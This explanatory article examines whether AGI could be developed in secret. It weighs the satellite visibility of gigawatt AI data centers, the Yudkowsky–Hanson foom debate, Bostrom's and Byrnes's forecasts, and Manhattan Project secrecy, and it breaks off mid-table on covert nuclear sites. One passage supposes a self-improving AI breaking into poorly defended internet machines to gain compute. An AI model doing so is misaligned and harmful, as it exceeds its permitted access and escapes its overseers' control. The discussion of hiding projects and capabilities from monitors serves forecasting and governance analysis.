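# Can AGI still be built in secret? Forecasts of hidden projects and the visibility of gigawatt data centers

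## What a frontier training site is, and three things that can be kept secret

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can, and superintelligence is AI far beyond that. So far, the leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, have trained their models in data centers that can use as much electricity as a city, and anyone willing to pay for satellite images can watch the buildings go up. Early writers on AI risk often imagined instead that a small, little-noticed team or a secret state laboratory would build AGI. The visibility of these data centers makes some kinds of secrecy much harder but has little effect on others, and people who argue about "secret AGI" do not always have the same kind in mind.

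### What training takes

Most frontier systems are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Such a model is stored as a very long list of numbers, and training sets their values. The computer predicts what comes next in a stretch of text, checks the prediction against the real text and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve later predictions. It does this over a significant share of all the text on the internet. In later stages, the model also attempts tasks, and training makes it more likely to repeat what worked.

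Each step is trivial arithmetic, but there is an enormous amount of it. One arithmetic operation is a FLOP, short for floating-point operation, and the whole computation that produces a model is a training run. Writing for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the chips, power and money going into AI, Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts a recent frontier run at around 10^26 FLOP, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. If everyone on Earth did one of these calculations every second, the job would take about 400 million years. A comparison in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* uses a tablet instead. Apple's 2024 iPad Pro does 38 trillion operations a second, and it would need some 400,000 years to train Grok 4, the model of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP that xAI released in July 2025. (It would also run out of memory.)

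Developers shorten the wait by splitting the work among many chips. The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100: one H100-equivalent, or H100e, is a capacity of about 1.98 × 10^15 eight-bit operations per second, the H100's peak rate. People in the field use the word "compute" both for this sort of capacity and for the total amount of calculation in a task. xAI trained Grok 4 on roughly 100,000 H100e, so the shortest possible time for the run is easy to work out:

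5 × 10^26 FLOP ÷ (100,000 × 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP per second) ≈ 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days.

A real run takes longer, because chips sit idle part of the time while data arrives or other chips finish their work. By the same arithmetic, the largest site known today could train Grok 4 in two days. Developers build such sites for larger runs. The compute used in frontier training runs has been growing about fivefold a year, and the sites have grown to keep up.

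The chips have to exchange results constantly, so builders pack them close together. A standard Nvidia rack, a cabinet a little over two meters tall, holds 72 of them and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Nearly all of that electricity becomes heat. Fans can't remove it quickly enough, so a liquid coolant runs through metal plates mounted on the chips and transfers the heat to a water circuit. The water then releases the heat outdoors, either through cooling towers, where some of the water evaporates, or through chillers that blow outside air over coils of refrigerant. Analysts can estimate a building's power from this equipment, which sits on the roof or beside the walls. The equipment also uses a lot of electricity. According to Ostrovsky, less than half the power in an AI data center goes to the chips.

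Running a finished model, called inference, takes on the order of 100 trillion operations per question, so a single frontier training run takes about as much computation as answering a trillion questions. Developers use the same data centers, and often the same chips, for training, inference and a great deal of research. Ostrovsky reports that at OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, the final training run accounts for less than a quarter of what the company spends on research and development compute. The rest goes to experiments, failed approaches and models that are never released.

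### How big the largest sites are

A data center's electricity capacity can be given as IT power, which is the most its computers can draw, or as facility power, which also includes cooling, lighting and electrical losses. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI converts IT power to facility power by multiplying by 1.2 for very large operators such as Google and Amazon, and by 1.4 for everyone else, when it has no better information. Both measures are capacities, and a site draws 60 to 80% of its capacity on average.

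Epoch AI counts a group of buildings as one data center if they run AI chips, have a common hardware owner or operator, and stand near each other (less than 10 km apart, as a rule of thumb). By that definition, the largest known site is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which xAI (now SpaceXAI) built. The table below lists the top five at the end of November 2026; the last column is compute divided by power.

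| Site | Owner | IT power (MW) | Compute (H100e) | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |

Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, ranks second in power but third in compute. Amazon fills its sites with its own Trainium chips, which appear from the table to deliver less compute per watt than Nvidia's newest chips. A site's power is therefore a fair but imperfect guide to its compute.

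The numbers are estimates from satellite images, permits and company documents. Epoch AI expects roughly four in five of its IT power estimates to be no more than 1.4 times too high or too low (*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, 2026). For Colossus 2, that gives a range of roughly 890 to 1,740 MW, so the order of the top few sites is somewhat uncertain. The ranking also includes only known sites. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79%, though it has looked hardest for the biggest sites and expects to have missed few of them.

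The average US residential customer used 865 kilowatt-hours a month in 2024, according to the US Energy Information Administration, or about 1.2 kilowatts on average. A steady gigawatt (1,000 MW) would supply about 840,000 such homes, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) rounds up to a million. A site with a gigawatt of capacity, running at 60 to 80% of it, uses as much electricity as 500,000 to 675,000 homes. The city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Colossus 2 has a capacity of perhaps 1.5 to 1.7 gigawatts, including cooling and losses.

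As a rule of thumb, Epoch AI currently puts the cost of a site at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion goes to servers and networking and $12 billion to land, buildings and utility works. At that rate, Colossus 2 has cost about $47 billion. Few companies can raise that much, and few governments could spend it without someone noticing it in the budget.

The sites have reached this size quickly. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a timeline of the site, begins in February 2025, when workers were clearing land next to an existing building. By October the first 239 MW were running. Running capacity was 490 MW in April 2026 and 946 MW in June. In August, Epoch AI projected 1,531 MW for early 2027.

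Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for compute in a single data center had doubled every seven months since August 2024, growing 3.3 times a year. The estimate is based on only ten record-holders, and when the analysts randomly varied the data to simulate errors in it, most of the resulting growth rates fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year. The record for power has grown more slowly. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that it was doubling every ten months, having risen from 237 MW in August 2024 to 946 MW in June 2026. Compute has grown faster than power because chips have improved. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) described the same pattern over an earlier period, when the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months because their owners bought more and better chips.

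This difference matters for secrecy because frontier sites get bigger and easier to see every year, while the compute that was at the frontier two years ago fits into a smaller and smaller building. In September 2024 Colossus 1, the older xAI site in Memphis, needed 139 MW of IT power to run 100,000 H100e. At Colossus 2's ratio, the same compute takes about 85 MW.

### Existence, purpose and capability

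Epoch AI's explainer on data centers says that cooling equipment on this scale is hard to miss, which makes the popular comparison between AI development and the Manhattan Project, the secret American effort to build the atomic bomb, "somewhat inapt". Epoch AI adds that outsiders often do not know for sure who is using the compute in a finished data center. These claims are compatible because the first is about whether a site can be seen and the second is about who uses it. A developer or a government might want to hide three such facts, which the invented examples below illustrate.

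Hidden existence means that nobody outside the project knows the site is there. For example, a government could dig a hall into the rock beside a hydroelectric dam, fill it with 50,000 H100e of chips bought through shell companies, and let the river carry off the heat. The early forecasts were about this kind of secrecy. It gets harder as a site grows, because all the power the site uses has to leave as heat. With current chips, this hall would need only about 40 MW, while one as powerful as Colossus 2 would need thirty times that.

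When a site has a hidden purpose, its location is public but outsiders are wrong about what it is used for. Suppose a cloud company opens a 400 MW campus, invites the local press and describes it as a service for banks and hospitals, but for five months most of its chips train a model for a defense ministry. A foreign analyst could estimate the site's power to within a few percent and still not know about the training. The buildings need not reveal it, because one data center can run many jobs at once or divide its chips among several customers. Colossus 2, for example, serves three: SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor, a maker of coding tools. Outsiders may have to guess who uses a site even when nobody is trying to deceive them. On October 30, 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* listed Meta as the user of QTS Cedar Rapids, with the word "speculative" beside the name. Epoch AI expects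 that site, in Iowa, to outgrow the present Colossus 2.

Hidden capability means that outsiders don't know what a model can do. Suppose a laboratory trains a model at a campus it has announced under its own name, and even publishes the size of the run. In March its researchers discover that the model can do most of their own work. They keep it as an internal model, which the laboratory may be using but has not released, and the public hears of it in November. From the outside, the campus looks the same in April as it did in February. Knowing the compute helps somewhat, since larger runs have tended to produce more capable models, but it isn't enough to determine what the model can do. As Ostrovsky points out, better software and hardware keep lowering the cost of reaching a given level of capability, so an unchanged site can produce a much stronger model than it did a year before.

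A government that hides a training site will usually hide its purpose and its models too, but outsiders who find the site learn little about either. A project can also be secret from some people and not others. Foreign intelligence services may know all about a data center that no newspaper has mentioned, and a treaty inspector may need proof of something that both the intelligence services and the press have long suspected.

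A claim such as "the end of secret AGI" may therefore be true of only some kinds of secrecy. If AGI takes a site like Colossus 2, outsiders will very probably know where its developer trained it, but they may still learn months late that AGI exists. If AGI takes only as much compute as Grok 4 did, a site of about 85 MW would be enough with today's chips. Epoch AI says it has the most trouble finding sites below 100 MW, so outsiders may not even know that the site exists.

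## Early forecasts that a small hidden team would build AGI

The best-known forecast that a small team would build AGI came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In late 2008 he defended it on a blog he shared with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who thought it very unlikely. They debated it in person at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011, and MIRI published the whole exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

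### A brain in a box in a basement

In the Jane Street debate, Yudkowsky called his scenario "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he had picked up from someone else. A team much like the AGI projects of the day finds a few deep insights and combines them with other researchers' published work. Working in its basement, the team builds an AI just smart enough to reprogram itself. Each improvement makes the AI better at reprogramming itself, and it continues until it can outcompete the rest of the world. The debaters called this "foom". Yudkowsky expected it to take weeks or hours rather than years, although he wrote in 2008 that his argument would still hold even if it took two years.

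Secrecy was a smaller part of this forecast than its reputation suggests. When an audience member asked Yudkowsky whether the team would release anything before it had the thing that takes over the world, he joked, "We were not planning to have any windows in the basement." He had already joked that his institute would keep its best insights private and hope that everyone else published theirs. More seriously, he said he would prefer more secrecy in the field because it gives an advantage to whoever has the most insight in one place.

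But the institute was hardly hidden. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, an essay that scores the two men's predictions, the institute's website asked for money in 2006 to build a self-improving AI. Anyone could know that the team existed and what it was for. Only its progress would be secret, which makes this a case of hidden capability. The word "unnoticed" comes from Hanson, who in 2013 summarized the view as being about "a cheap, unnoticed, and initially low-ability AI". Such an AI might go unnoticed because nobody thought it worth looking at.

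Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson worried much about a hidden government laboratory. Yudkowsky said "nothing" happens when governments try to develop AI, because they pick the wrong people and want a progress report in two years. Hanson thought a country in a total war would be wise to keep a military technology to itself, but he said secrecy usually backfires otherwise, because the country loses whatever the rest of the world would have added.

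### Hanson's case for a broad advance

Hanson started from an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to improve its own tools in private until it can emerge and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart understood very early that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he had a skilled group working on this. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed.

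Hanson argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as the big ones, and that these come from a large community of people who build and use the tools. He didn't think Engelbart had missed some key idea. A team that works in isolation loses the community's insights, and it can't keep its own secret for long because employees change jobs and researchers talk at conferences. If it has thirty insights that nobody else has, its rivals have thirty of their own. Hanson compared a mind to New York City, which is good because of thousands of small things, so a new city in the desert couldn't surpass it just by having a better street plan.

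He expected machine intelligence to make the world economy grow much faster, but he thought many firms would share the growth. He granted one exception, for scanning a human brain and running a model of it on a computer. Such a model is useless until nearly everything in it is right, so the first team to succeed might leap ahead if computing were cheap by then.

According to Kaj Sotala's summary of the debate included in the book, Hanson gave under a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning, while Yudkowsky gave over 10%. The audience at Jane Street favored Yudkowsky by 45 to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 after it.

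Other early writers are harder to classify because their best-known ideas leave open who would build the machine. According to Yudkowsky in 2011, the mathematician I. J. Good contributed the idea of a feedback loop in which smarter machines design still smarter ones, which Good called an "intelligence explosion". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, wrote that nobody could predict events past the point where something smarter than people exists. Neither idea requires a small or secret team. Ray Kurzweil extrapolated from the steady improvement of computer chips, which is an industry-wide trend. Hans Moravec did the same in 1988, when he estimated that the supercomputers of about 2008 would match the human brain. Only large institutions owned supercomputers, so his forecast implied, if anything, a big and conspicuous machine. Ben Goertzel did expect that a small group could build AGI,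 but he ran his OpenCog project publicly, as open-source software.

### Bostrom on project size and monitoring

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that AI might need a very large research program or only a small group, and that "a lone hacker scenario cannot be excluded either". He thought the size of the project depended on the design. One person might build the first self-improving AI if it was a simple system that required only a few correct principles, but the project would be large if the system had many parts to tune and a great deal of knowledge to load by hand. A small project was also more likely to make the final breakthrough if most of the earlier work was already public. In another chapter, he wrote that the first human-level machine might come from "a large project involving pricey supercomputers".

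Even a short period of secrecy could matter, by Bostrom's arithmetic. In his example, a project takes nine months to get from human-level AI to AI that does most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to reach superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would then finish three months before its closest rival reached the self-improvement stage. Six months is not an unusual lead. Bostrom looked at six technologies that the superpowers raced for, including the atomic bomb and spaceflight, and found gaps between first and second place ranging from one month to sixty.

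Those projects all needed a lot of hardware. He thought mathematical discoveries might be a closer comparison, and he gave an example that was both small and secret. British government cryptographers knew two of the central ideas of modern cryptography by the early 1970s, before academics published them in 1976 and 1978. Outsiders learned of the British work only later.

Bostrom expected governments to want to nationalize any project on their territory that seemed close to success, and powerful states to steal or destroy foreign ones. But he noted that intelligence agencies "do not appear to be looking very hard", and guessed that they would start once prestigious scientists thought superintelligence might be near. He thought agencies could track the leader fairly easily by watching the few best-funded projects, but would find it much harder to stop everybody, because many small groups and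 individuals can make some progress. He added that projects are easier to watch when they need a lot of physical capital. Frontier AI projects have needed a lot of it so far.

### Why a basement seemed big enough

Yudkowsky's scenario depends on three claims: progress toward AGI is limited mainly by missing insights, ordinary hardware is already sufficient, and self-improvement is fast and stays in one place.

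Yudkowsky argued from the size of the genome that the brain's design must be fairly compact, however powerful it is. Human DNA comes to about 750 megabytes, at least 90% of which he took to be junk, and some 30,000 genes have to specify the entire body. He then compared what cognitive scientists already understood with what they didn't, and guessed that about ten more major insights would be enough to build AGI. He said the number was definitely more than one and probably fewer than a hundred. A few very good researchers could find ten insights, and a larger budget wouldn't obviously help them do it faster.

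In 2008 Yudkowsky suspected that a mind about as capable as a human's could run on an ordinary desktop computer, "or maybe even a desktop computer from 1996". He called this "a very rough eyeball estimate" with no real numbers behind it. He thought evolution had designed the brain poorly, noting that neurons fire at most a hundred or so times a second while a processor performs billions of steps. He also thought a well-designed mind would need less data, so a handful of programmers could teach it at first.

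Yudkowsky's third claim was that an AI rewriting its own code would either stop improving almost at once or improve faster and faster. When people improve their tools, their brains stay the same, but such an AI would be improving the system that makes the improvements. He expected the gains to stay within one project because the AI projects of 2008 had nothing in common. A change that helped one program would not help another built differently, so projects would have little to trade or copy. If the AI needed more computing power, it could break into poorly defended machines on the internet.

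If all three claims hold, outsiders have almost nothing to observe. The team buys no unusual equipment and hires few people, and by the time its AI does anything remarkable, it is too late to respond. The hardware claim matters most for secrecy because, if it is false, even a team with all the right insights needs investors, chip suppliers, a power contract and a very large building.

### How the forecasts have fared

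The record of deep learning, the training of large neural networks, also contradicts the hardware claim most plainly. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* dates the change to 2012, when the programmers of AlexNet, an image-recognition system, ran a neural network on graphics chips, which let them make it much bigger. From then until 2020, the compute used in leading training runs doubled about every six months. A good desktop from 2008, at perhaps 50 billion operations a second, would need more than 300 million years to train Grok 4. Even Keen Technologies, a startup the essay cites for its frugality, buys machines that would easily have been the world's most powerful supercomputer in 2008.

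Hanson's forecasts were much more accurate. In 2011 he wrote that AI usually succeeds once cheaper hardware lets people apply old methods "more vigorously", which describes the following decade fairly well. He also expected AI designs to converge, as car and computer designs had, so that an improvement to one would help the others. They did converge on the transformer, a type of neural network, and a better transformer is useful for text, speech and images.

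The claim about insight is harder to judge. The transformer was an important idea, and better algorithms have kept lowering the compute needed for a given result. But Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described GPT-4 as a hundred or so small improvements on GPT-3, which sounds like Hanson's view. One reader of the essay credited Hanson with expecting heavy capital investment and large projects that sell their output to the world, and Yudkowsky with expecting AI to come sooner and be more general. That division of credit seems about right. Another reader objected that developers mostly train each new model from scratch and that, as Yudkowsky had predicted, two language models can't directly exchange what they have learned.

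Hanson misjudged some things too. He had hopes for Cyc, a project to type common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, and he thought brain emulations were somewhat more likely to arrive first than human-programmed AI. He was right about hardware, but his argument was about how innovations spread, and it gives no particular reason to expect that a handful of companies would own most of the largest machines.

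The table compares the forecasts with the frontier at the end of 2026. "No claim" means the idea the writer is known for doesn't imply a forecast either way.

| Writer | Team size | Compute needed | Secrecy | Speed of the final rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2008–2013 | One small team: contradicted | Perhaps a desktop: contradicted | Progress hidden, project public: unresolved | Weeks or hours, perhaps two years: unresolved |
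| Hanson, 2008–2013 | Many teams that build on each other's work: borne out | Progress comes largely from cheaper hardware: borne out | Most secrets leak: unresolved | Fast, but shared across the economy: unresolved |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Large or small: no claim | Possibly costly supercomputers: borne out | Projects with much physical capital are easier to watch: borne out | More likely weeks to months than decades: unresolved |
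| Moravec, 1988 | No claim | A supercomputer of about 2008: unresolved | No claim | No claim |
| Good | No claim | No claim | No claim | An "explosion" of self-improvement: unresolved |

Moravec's entry is unresolved because he estimated what it takes to match a brain, and the compute used to train today's models doesn't settle that. The whole last column is unresolved because its forecasts concern the stage at which AI does most of the work of improving AI. Many firms have kept up with one another so far, as Hanson would expect, but AI hasn't reached that stage yet, so this could also be consistent with Yudkowsky's forecast.

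Calling the forecasts "contradicted" is a judgment about how AI developed, which doesn't settle what is possible. Yudkowsky's guess about the desktop concerned a well-designed mind, and nobody has shown that such a mind can't exist. He also wasn't certain that it would come first. In a 2013 technical report, he said he expected AI "to be mostly about algorithms", but couldn't rule out that a large agency would build it on huge amounts of hardware from the beginning.

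### Yudkowsky's later view

Yudkowsky has acknowledged part of this. In September 2021 he wrote that deep learning had scaled and generalized much faster and earlier than in the picture he had presented to Hanson. He concluded that reality could be more extreme than the cautious version of his own case, and didn't see this as a reason to expect a gentler rise. In a discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, quoted in the essay, he accepted that many of the interesting results now came from "people spending huge compute", and that AGI would probably come the same way if it came soon. He attributed this to "cognitive limitations of the researchers rather than a basic fact about computer science", meaning that people need so much hardware because they haven't found the better method.

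By then he had more or less stopped predicting that AGI would come from a basement. In another conversation that month, he said he expected DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, to build it first, with others between three months and two years behind. He pictured a system that its owners could make more capable by adding computing power. He still wanted the results kept secret, even though the laboratory itself would be well known. He said that if 150 employees know how something works, it will get out, so he wanted laboratories to let small groups do research that they wouldn't share even with their colleagues.

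In March 2023 Yudkowsky went further in an essay for *TIME*, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He called for governments to shut down all the large clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used for AI, cap the compute in any training run, and track all GPUs sold. He argued that if intelligence showed a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, other countries should fear a violation of the ban more than a shooting war. These proposals assume that AGI takes far more chips than fit in a desktop computer, and that spies can find them.

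The scoring essay takes this as a sign that he no longer thought algorithms were the key, but Yudkowsky's wish to lower the ceiling over the years, to make up for more efficient training methods, suggests otherwise. He evidently still expected the hardware requirement to shrink, in which case tracking big clusters would only be a temporary solution.

### Byrnes's case for a much cheaper kind of AI

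In 2025 Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, defended a scenario close to the original one, though he knew that most people in AI safety regarded it as extremely unlikely or already refuted. Byrnes doesn't think large language models will ever lead to AGI. He expects it to come from a different kind of AI that learns roughly as the human brain does, and he thinks the size of today's data centers doesn't indicate what that AI will need.

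His main evidence is the brain. He argues that the cortex is more or less a single learning algorithm, repeated across about 100 million similar units. Its design has to fit into a genome of about 25,000 genes, along with the design of the rest of the body. This is the argument Yudkowsky made in 2011. People invented farming, computers and rockets with that same design, unmodified. He concludes that a fairly simple and very general way of learning must exist, and that nobody has found it yet.

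Byrnes guesses that training such an AI to human level would take about a thousandth of the compute that developers were putting into language models in 2022. OpenAI's GPT-4, from about that time, took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the new system would need about 2 × 10^22. On ten H100s running at their peak rate, the calculation is short:

2 × 10^22 FLOP ÷ (10 × 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP per second) ≈ 1 million seconds, or 12 days.

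Ten H100s use about as much electricity as a dozen American homes. Grok 4 took 25,000 times as much computation.

Byrnes also expects a sudden rise to superintelligence, taking at most two years and about thirty person-years of research after the new method first does something impressive. Self-improvement could speed this up but isn't necessary, and neither is secrecy. He expects researchers to develop the method in public, in papers and shared code about toy problems that few other people take seriously. Once it works, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train such a system. He therefore considers it only marginally helpful for governments to know where all the giant data centers are.

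Byrnes doesn't accept the objection that someone would already have found such a powerful method if it existed. He says simple ideas sometimes arrive late, and gives wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin as examples. He adds that a long search doesn't prove that the answer is complicated, since many mathematical proofs look elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to find.

 

A better objection is that an incomplete version of the method should already be useful, so companies would notice it, invest heavily and improve it gradually, long before it reached superintelligence. Byrnes replies that something would have to hold the method back after it had become impressive, and he can't think what that would be. Critics have also pointed out that several alternatives to the transformer perform only about as well as it does, which suggests that most of the gains come from scale. This is weaker evidence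 than it seems, because all the alternatives might share the same limitation.

Others doubt the timing. Byrnes expects his new kind of AI in perhaps 5 to 25 years, but neuroscience is an old field and hasn't found the brain's algorithm yet. If language models stall, the main reason for expecting AGI soon is gone. One critic, who expects a slower rise than Byrnes does, still saw a reason to take the forecast seriously. By a rough estimate, a human brain performs the equivalent of 3 × 10^23 FLOP in a lifetime. That much computation cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 five years later, which means many more groups can afford to experiment at that scale. The critic didn't think this alone justified putting the probability of AGI within ten years above about 25%.

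Byrnes's figure for hardware may well be too low. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and if a model stored one byte for each, it would need 100 terabytes of memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so it would take 1,250 of them to hold the model, and more to train it. But at the efficiency of xAI's first Memphis site, 1,250 H100s need less than 2 MW, and ten times as many would need about 17 MW. Epoch AI already has trouble finding sites below 100 MW. Even if the project Byrnes describes needed a thousand times more hardware than he estimates, satellite images would be of little use for detecting it.

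## The Manhattan Project and later hidden state programs

Yudkowsky and Hanson gave little thought to secret government laboratories, but people who worry about them usually have the Manhattan Project in mind. Between 1942 and 1945 the United States built the atomic bomb without the knowledge of most of its citizens and, apparently, its enemies. If a state could hide a project with half a million workers and several new towns, it might also be able to hide a data center.

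The Manhattan Project is a weaker precedent for building AGI in secret than it looks, because many people could see that the project existed and the Soviet Union learned a great deal about the work inside it.

### How large the project was

The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *The Manhattan Project*, puts the project's wartime cost at $2 billion, or $30 to $50 billion in today's money. The B-29 bomber cost more, at $3 billion. From 1939 to 1941, the US government spent about $15 million in total on research into nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. By 1944, the Army was spending that much every six days.

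Most of the money went to making the bomb's fuel. The Army spent 63% at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where it separated the rare kind of uranium a bomb needs, and 21% at Hanford, Washington, where reactors made plutonium. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, accounted for about 4%. Several hundred smaller sites did the rest of the work.

The Manhattan Project's workforce peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, but Wellerstein (2013) estimates in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* that about 485,000 people, roughly one American in 250, had worked on the bomb by August 1945. In an average month, a fifth of Hanford's construction workers left, taking with them whatever they had learned from what they saw there.

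The electricity is the easiest thing to compare with a modern data center, though a wrong figure has circulated for decades. Kenneth Nichols, the Army engineer in charge of the Manhattan District, wrote in his memoirs that Oak Ridge used a seventh of all the electricity generated in the United States. Reed, in *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, checked this against the records for August 1945, the month of heaviest use:

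200 million kWh ÷ 744 hours ≈ 269 MW

200 million kWh ÷ 22,700 million kWh generated nationally ≈ 0.9%

Reed suspects that Nichols was thinking of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the regional power company, since Oak Ridge could draw about an eighth of the company's capacity. Colossus 2 at a normal load uses three to five times as much electricity as Oak Ridge did. But the country now generates about sixteen times as much as it did in 1945, so Colossus 2's share of the national supply is only about a quarter of Oak Ridge's.

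### What workers, Congress and the public knew

The government could not hide a construction site with 45,000 workers from the people who lived nearby, so it concentrated on hiding what its sites were for. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, called compartmentalization "the very heart of security". Each person learned only what the job required. The rules also restricted talk between divisions, and Henry Smyth, a physicist who ran two of them, joked that he wasn't allowed to talk to himself. At Oak Ridge, women watched gauges and turned dials without knowing that they were steering streams of uranium.

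Officials deliberately gave the project dull names. The Uranium Committee became the S-1 Committee, and the Army called its new organization the Manhattan Engineer District because its first offices were in New York. The Manhattan name became better cover after most of the work moved to Tennessee.

To keep the atomic bomb project secret from Germany, the government also hid it from most of Congress. At the end of 1942 Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime science, asked President Roosevelt for $400 million to be spent at the president's discretion. Bush wrote that defending the request before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy". Wellerstein (2011) explains in *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* that Bush also feared the committee would think the bomb was science fiction. The project eventually cost about five times that amount. According to the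 National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*, congressional leaders who knew the secret hid the money in larger bills and told other members not to ask about it.

Members of Congress asked about the Manhattan Project despite its secrecy. Senator Harry Truman, whose committee investigated war spending, tried to look into it until Secretary of War Henry Stimson persuaded him to stop. Truman had by then worked out part of its purpose, and Wellerstein notes that Truman told a constituent about it. Patterson (1945), the under secretary of war, wrote that Congress was growing impatient about the size and cost of a project that members could learn nothing about officially. The War Department had turned down a visit by Truman's committee to the Hanford area, and a congressman on the military appropriations subcommittee had insisted on seeing the project.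 So Congress knew that a large, expensive project existed, and the administration was running out of ways to avoid explaining it.

Newspapers mostly censored themselves at the request of the Office of Censorship, which could only ask and reprimand. The New York Review of Science Fiction's *Beyond "Deadline"* (2017) describes a confidential note that the Office's director sent in June 1943 to 2,000 daily papers, 11,000 weeklies and every radio station in the country. The note asked them not to mention atomic energy, heavy water or cyclotrons, among other things. It must have kept a lot out of print, but it also revealed to everyone who received it which subjects mattered.

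At least one newspaper ignored the rules. In March 1944 John Raper, a columnist for the Cleveland Press, wrote about a "mystery city" after a vacation in New Mexico. He named Los Alamos, put its population at five or six thousand, and said the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was in charge. He also repeated local talk of huge explosions and a rumor about a beam that could stop aircraft engines. Wellerstein (2013), in *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks*, thinks a spy interested in nuclear weapons would have found the column well worth following up. Groves kept other newspapers from picking up the story. He also considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific, but dropped the idea when he learned that Raper was in his sixties.

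Army investigators handled more than 1,500 cases of leaked information, according to the official history described in *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (Aftergood, 2014). Most involved careless talk. In 1943 several ministers in the South preached about the devastating energy in tiny quantities of uranium-235, and investigators traced the sermons to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

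### What enemies and allies knew

Germany seems to have learned almost nothing about the project, and Wellerstein attributes this partly to luck, since there were plenty of clues. But Germany had less reason to look for them than the Americans supposed. In early 1942 its army had concluded that a bomb was possible but would take too long and cost too much for a war it expected to win soon. Germany had no weapons program after that, but the Americans still believed they were in a race. It took them until late 1944, more than two years later, to become more or less sure that Germany posed no atomic threat.

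Britain was a partner in the project. Its scientists had persuaded the Americans that a bomb was feasible, and a British delegation worked at Los Alamos. The project tried and failed to keep out the Soviet Union, which was also an ally. Los Alamos National Laboratory now lists four Soviet spies who worked there: Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer. Groves's security force tapped telephones and read mail but caught none of the four (Wellerstein, 2015, *Why spy?*).

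The officials in charge thought prompt action had kept any substantial amount of information from getting out, according to an internal history from 1944 quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*. Until 1995 the public knew of only two spies at Los Alamos, according to Klehr and Haynes's *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (2019), which identified Seborer as the fourth more than seventy years after he started. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb 49 months after the first American explosion. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) repeats the common claim that Stalin knew of the project long before anyone officially told Truman.

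The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov had helped discover in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits by itself. In 1942, according to the Linda Hall Library, he searched the physics journals and found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published anything on fission for two years. Without any help from spies, he concluded that all three countries must be building a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin to say so. He was right about Britain and the United States, but the German army had just decided against building one.

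It isn't clear that the letter had any effect. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says that Flerov first sent calculations and a sketch of a bomb to Igor Kurchatov, his former supervisor, who didn't reply, and that Stalin may never have seen the second letter. But the clue was available to anybody. TIME reported that "atom-smashing" research at the University of California had become secret, and that *The Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, had gone from two issues a month to one because there was so little nonsecret research to print.

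### Covert nuclear sites since 1945

Later nuclear programs had to hide from satellites and high-altitude aircraft as well as from spies. The table covers five well-known cases. The start dates are approximate, so the periods are too.

| Site | Type and size | From start of work to exposure | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimona, Israel | Reactor, about 25 MW of heat | 2 to 3 years, to December 1960 | Spy-plane photographs and human sources |
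| Natanz, Iran | Enrichment plant with room for about 50,000 centrifuges | About 2 years, to August 2002 | An exiled opposition group announced it |
| Al Kibar, Syria | Reactor, about 25 MW of heat | About 6 years, to 2007 | Photographs from inside the building, which Israel obtained |
| Fordow, Iran | Enrichment plant for about 3,000 centrifuges | 2 to 3 years, to September 2009 | Western intelligence agencies, which had watched it before the announcement |
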